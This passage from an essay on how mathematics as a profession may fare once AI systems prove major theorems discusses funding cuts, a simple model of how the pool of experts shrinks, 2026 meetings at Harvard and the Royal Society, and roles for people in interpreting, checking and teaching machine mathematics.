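Universities say that students learn more from people who do research, much as the Prussian ministry believed two centuries ago. Collas thinks this was always a bluff. He writes that mathematicians are "funded as if theorems were the product" and justify that funding by their teaching, but that their real product is understanding, which nobody has worked out how to buy.

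Teaching will probably remain a reason to employ mathematicians as long as students want human teachers, but a university can keep the teaching and drop the research. In 2021 the University of Leicester decided to stop research in pure mathematics and have lecturers on teaching-only contracts cover the courses. Park recalls that in 2023 West Virginia University voted to close its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics to help fill a budget gap. Neither university was reacting to AI proofs, which hardly existed yet. Park expects most of the decline to come from decisions that are harder to notice and look sensible at the time, such as leaving a post vacant, dropping a year-long course or admitting one fewer doctoral student.

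A few posts are safer. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) point out in *Mathematics of the Future* that donors gave some endowments specifically for academic mathematics, and that universities generally cannot spend this money on anything else.

### Governments, donors and companies

An American professor's university normally pays nine months' salary. An NSF grant can pay for up to two more months in the summer, as well as for students, postdocs and travel. A professor who loses a grant rarely loses their job, but may be unable to hire a student or postdoc.

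The US National Science Foundation judges proposals on their "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts", which include training people. For 2026 the White House proposed cutting funding for the part of the foundation that includes mathematics by about two-thirds. Congress refused, but public funding for pure mathematics was evidently insecure for reasons unrelated to whether people or AI find the proofs.

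British mathematicians have relied more on an economic argument. Collas cites studies that attribute £495 billion of the UK's output and 4.2 million jobs in 2023 to the mathematical sciences, and that link 18 percent of France's GDP to mathematics. As he points out, such studies measure the activity that mathematics makes possible. Most of that activity could continue if a machine supplied the mathematics. The argument has also had limited success. In 2020 the British government promised an extra £300 million over five years for the mathematical sciences and delivered less than half. Durham Mathematics School's *AI doesn’t add up if you neglect the mathematicians* (2025) lists later cuts to a schools programme and an adult numeracy programme.

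Governments also fund pure research because some of it may prove useful, but that is no reason to pay people for it if machines can do it. Training is a stronger reason. Etingof and Gerovitch note that PhDs who leave academia have had excellent job prospects, though employers hired them for analytical skills that AI may also supply. Understanding remains as good a reason as ever, since a government that wants people who understand mathematics must still pay to educate them. Persuading a finance ministry of this is difficult. András Juhász writes on Proofs and Prompts that pure mathematics sits between science and art, which has often made it hard to justify to funding agencies.

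Private donors can ignore this difficulty. The Simons Foundation, which the geometer and hedge-fund founder Jim Simons set up with his wife Marilyn, has given selected mathematicians $100,000 a year for their research. Donors who love mathematics can keep funding mathematicians even when machines prove theorems. But few people have both the money and the interest to do this, and some recent donors are more interested in AI. The trading firm XTX Markets finances the AI for Math Fund, which awarded $18 million in 2025, largely for AI tools and data.

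For now, AI companies pay mathematicians well. In Boston Review, Michael Harris quotes an email that offered mathematicians $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train an AI model to read research papers. Collas reports that AI companies have commissioned new mathematical writing because models learned less than expected from published papers and online forums. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, announced that he was taking time away from mathematics to work for Google DeepMind (Freiberger and Thomas, *ICM 2026*, 2026). This pay depends on experts still being able to improve the models. If they succeed, the companies will have less reason to keep paying them.

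### How quickly the experts could disappear

Suppose 1,000 people a year finish training as experts in research mathematics, and each works for 30 years. The world then has 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 experts, and every year 1,000 retire and 1,000 replace them.

Now suppose that money becomes scarce and only 333 people enter each year, a third as many as before. Retirements continue at 1,000 a year, because the people retiring entered before the cut. The pool shrinks by 667 a year, so it loses half its members in about 22 years (15,000 ÷ 667). After 30 years it settles at 10,000.

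The pool takes longer to recover than to shrink. Park estimates that training a mathematician takes ten to fifteen years. If universities start training 1,000 people a year again as soon as the pool has halved, and training takes ten years, the first of the larger classes finishes 32 years after the cut. The pool then takes another 30 years to recover.

| Years after the cut | New experts per year | Experts |
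|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 333 | 23,300 |
| 22½ | 333 | 15,000 |
| 30 | 333 | 10,000 |
| 32½ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 62½ | 1,000 | 30,000 |

The cuts so far are much smaller. Harris says the United States lost 200 mathematics PhDs in 2026 through cuts to graduate programmes, about a tenth of the number its universities award in a year. A permanent cut of a tenth would eventually reduce the pool in the example to 27,000. The calculation also leaves out mid-career moves to companies, which would speed up the decline, and the chance that AI will shorten training. Collas thinks a doctoral student can already use AI to test an idea in an afternoon, which would once have taken months.

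Small specialities could disappear long before the pool of mathematicians does. Suppose a subject gains a new expert once a decade on average, at random times, and each stays active for about 30 years, so that it has about three experts on average. The chance that it has none at a given time is e⁻³, or 5 percent. If recruitment falls to a third of that rate, the average falls to one expert and the chance of having none rises to e⁻¹, or 37 percent. Even with 10,000 mathematicians left in the world, there might be nobody who knows a theory that some machine proof relies on. This matters for the Riemann proof, which draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

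*Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the extreme case of a world with unlimited correct mathematics that almost nobody can understand. AI systems could still offer explanations, and a proof assistant could still confirm that the theorems were true, but hardly anyone could tell if an explanation was wrong or misleading.

### Warnings, meetings and proposals in 2026

Two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, about 150 students, postdocs and professors gathered at Berkeley to hear Ken Ono, who had left academia for the AI start-up Axiom. He told them they might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist" and needed to brace themselves. Quanta Magazine reports that the audience reacted with anger and frustration, and that questions interrupted Ono on every slide. One student was unsure what to take away from the talk.

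Aougab notes that people who work for AI start-ups are vastly over-represented among those announcing the end of human mathematics. The audience therefore had some reason to be suspicious, though Ono could still be right about the jobs.

We don't yet know how many students the news has put off. Etingof and Gerovitch mention that some young people are having second thoughts. Most of the doctoral students who started in autumn 2026 had applied the previous winter, before any of the famous proofs, so the first useful figures will be the applications for 2027.

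On 29 October, Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford convened a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London. Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026) quotes the Society's count of more than 300 participants, and Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports an online audience of over 750. Green opened by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat". The speakers discussed publishing, recognition, early-career researchers and the use of AI in research. The Society published a summary in November that reflects a range of views.

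A smaller meeting at Harvard the week before had produced specific recommendations. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry ask departments to stop giving most of the credit to whoever proves a result first, especially when an AI tool could have found the argument with little work. They want hiring committees to consider explanatory videos and evidence of good exposition. They suggest that, during the transition, departments could accept research statements that leave out future research, presumably because nobody can predict what will be left to do. They also ask universities and funding agencies to prioritize students and early-career mathematicians. Departments can change what they reward without spending much, but doing so won't create new posts by itself.

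To get positions funded, mathematicians would have to explain why the world needs many human experts, which is much harder than explaining why it needs a few.

The risk to small specialities is one argument for a large pool of mathematicians. Gamburd's comparison of trust in a proof to a promissory note suggests another, since the note is worth something only while enough people can redeem it. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue between two mathematicians, Koberda likes the idea of experts as an "intellectual reserve" and adds that people need to understand mathematics if they want to know what is going on around them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) makes a similar case for protecting mathematicians, especially those who prefer not to use AI, because they may still be needed.

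These are reasonable arguments for keeping a reserve of experts, but they don't establish how large it should be. If each expert costs $150,000 a year, a reserve of 30,000 costs $4.5 billion a year and a reserve of 10,000 costs $1.5 billion. A government could accept all of these arguments and still choose the smaller reserve.

Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* quotes Weinreich's call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". To protect human mathematicians, he wants departments to adopt anti-AI policies for student work, reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, and give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions. This would protect some careers for as long as universities agreed to fund them. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) asks whether AI-free papers are a good use of money if AI does some of the same work better, but still defends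 human mathematical traditions as something that each generation looks after for the next.

Boaz Barak, the Harvard computer scientist who wrote *Math after AI* and has also worked at OpenAI, does not think AI-free mathematics could survive as an academic field. He says it is unclear whether Weinreich's AI-free papers could cite results that AI had helped to prove, and he argues that anyone who cares about applications cannot turn down AI-enabled discoveries. He is fairly relaxed about where the money will come from because funding sources have changed before, as when the Medicis supported Galileo and the Royal Mint employed Newton. He expects teaching to matter as much as ever because he thinks people will need a good education to keep control of their future.

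Barak's strongest argument is that it takes a long time to find out whether research was useful. A government that replaced its mathematicians with AI systems might not know for decades whether it had lost anything, and rebuilding the pool of mathematicians would take decades more. This is a good reason not to cut quickly. The argument would weaken if AI also shortened the time between a discovery and its use, because the government would then find out sooner.

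### Interpreting what machines find

In 2000 *Nature* published a short story by Ted Chiang, written as an editorial from a future science journal. Enhanced "metahumans" are so far ahead that nobody has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. Some human scientists have left the field, while others now interpret the metahumans' publications and work out how their inventions function. Critics call this a waste of time, and the editor replies that people live in an economy of abundance and are not competing with the metahumans. Chiang's interpreters therefore don't have to persuade anyone to fund them.

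Mark Kisin, a number theorist at Harvard, has compared future mathematics departments to literature departments, where people mostly study books that others wrote. Literature departments have survived, largely because students take their courses, but they have shrunk. The number of English degrees awarded by American universities fell by about a third in the decade after 2012. The number of academic jobs in English advertised with the Modern Language Association, the main professional body, fell by more than half in the decade after 2007–08. Unlike proofs, novels also have millions of readers outside universities.

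Park proposes that mathematical institutes pay people to reconstruct and simplify important machine proofs, and that they produce explanations instead of publications. The Harvard participants want departments to count such work as an important contribution. A few dozen positions would cost little and could make a real difference in understanding a proof like that of the Riemann hypothesis.

AI could take over much of the work of explaining mathematics as it gets better at it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told a Stanford symposium in the spring that people may soon outsource thinking but can never outsource understanding, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026). He is right that nobody can understand a proof for someone else, but readers can still get the explanation from a machine. His point is therefore more reassuring for people who want to learn mathematics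 than for those who hope to earn a living by explaining it.

### Choosing the questions

Braverman wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to mathematics, including which mathematics is worth doing, rather than ask what will happen to it. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences also lists choosing promising questions among the tasks that will need human experts, in a report quoted by Tao (2026) in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. Etingof and Gerovitch agree, but concede that AI may eventually become better at choosing questions too.

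If the aim is to find mathematics that people care about, people must be the final judges of whether AI has succeeded, but that role doesn't guarantee anyone a salary. In practice, whoever pays for the computing chooses the questions, as OpenAI did when it set its agents to work on the prize problems. A company or ministry might hire mathematicians to advise it, but it might need only a few, since one adviser could provide enough questions for a great many machines.

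Collas discusses a young mathematician's fear that the profession will survive only to label machine results as "interesting" or "beautiful" so that companies can train their models. He replies that this arrangement would defeat itself, because people develop such judgement by doing research and lose it when they stop. If he is right, anyone who wants good judges will have to pay for research as well. Not every field works this way, since many good film critics have never made a film. His claim seems plausible for mathematics, where even reading a result takes years of practice, but nobody has tested it.

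### Teaching people who want to learn

Koberda's partner in *The Dialectical Theorem*, identified only as AK, doesn't think mathematicians need to convince society of anything. AK argues that some people will always choose to study mathematics and will want to learn it from human experts, so there will be demand for experts. AK states the preference for human teachers as an axiom.

There is some evidence for the axiom. Etingof and Gerovitch observe that students still go to university, even though they have had excellent free lectures and textbooks online for years. But they also go for the degree and the company, and a recorded lecture cannot answer questions as an AI tutor can. Freiberger and Thomas report that panellists at the mathematicians' congress in July described another reason to keep human teachers. Some students now try to have AI do all their thinking, and do well at first but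 fail later. A teacher who knows them can insist that they do the work.

The weak point in AK's argument is the step from teachers to experts. Most students who pay for mathematics courses want calculus or statistics, and someone can teach those subjects very well without ever having done research. The students who need a research mathematician are mainly those who hope to become one, and there will be fewer of them if there are no jobs afterwards.

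Training those students has also become harder. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* compares a doctorate to an apprenticeship, in which a student picks up judgement and habits by working among experts. Students have traditionally shown that they learned these by writing a thesis containing new theorems. Etingof and Gerovitch write that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, so a thesis is no longer good evidence of what its author can do. They would rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. The Harvard participants add that departments should value what a student learns from finding a proof independently, even if an AI system has already found one. A university would then be paying a student for several years to produce something it could get from AI in an afternoon. Universities already have undergraduates work through known results, but undergraduates usually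 pay tuition.

### Checking what the theorems mean

Somebody has to check that formal statements match what people intended. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, told the Stanford symposium that this is "still going to be a human activity".

The mistakes can be subtle. In Mathlib, the derivative of a function at a point where it has none is 0 by convention, which makes proofs much easier to write. The graph of |x| has a sharp corner at x = 0, but Lean will accept a proof that its derivative there is 0. Someone who writes "the derivative is 0" to mean "the graph is level here" has said less than they intended. Collas mentions a project whose members discovered halfway through that such a convention had changed the theorem they were proving.

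This work is essential, but pure mathematics may not need many people to do it. The formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. At ten minutes a line, one person could check them in 23 weeks. AI systems can also help by pointing out differences between a formal statement and the written one, though somebody still has to say which version they wanted. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands, Brune and van Erven (2026) insist that people remain responsible for understanding a result and standing behind its correctness.

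Mathematicians would have more to check outside pure mathematics. Park proposes public "offices of mathematical assurance", modelled on air-safety investigators, to examine machine reasoning in infrastructure, cryptography, medicine and finance. Governments have good reason to pay for this because a failure could be very expensive and the company selling a system should not be its only auditor.

Po-Shen Loh of Carnegie Mellon expects even more work of this kind. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, argues that people will have to stay in control of AI wherever it operates, from banking to drinking water, and that there will not be enough experts to do it. The UCLA computer scientist Amit Sahai also expects demand to grow (Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*), even though he thinks that AI is already producing beautiful new ideas and that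 everyone will soon know how it feels to be unable to keep up. Etingof and Gerovitch cite Sahai when they name AI safety as a promising source of jobs.

Loh says that similar logic applies to every industry. It is therefore an argument for training experts of all kinds, but only a weak one for paying people to study prime numbers. The best hope for pure mathematicians may be a law requiring their skills, but no regulator yet requires anyone to be able to follow a proof. Regulators do require pilots to practise flying by hand, so airlines pay for them to do it in simulators, even though autopilots do most of the flying.
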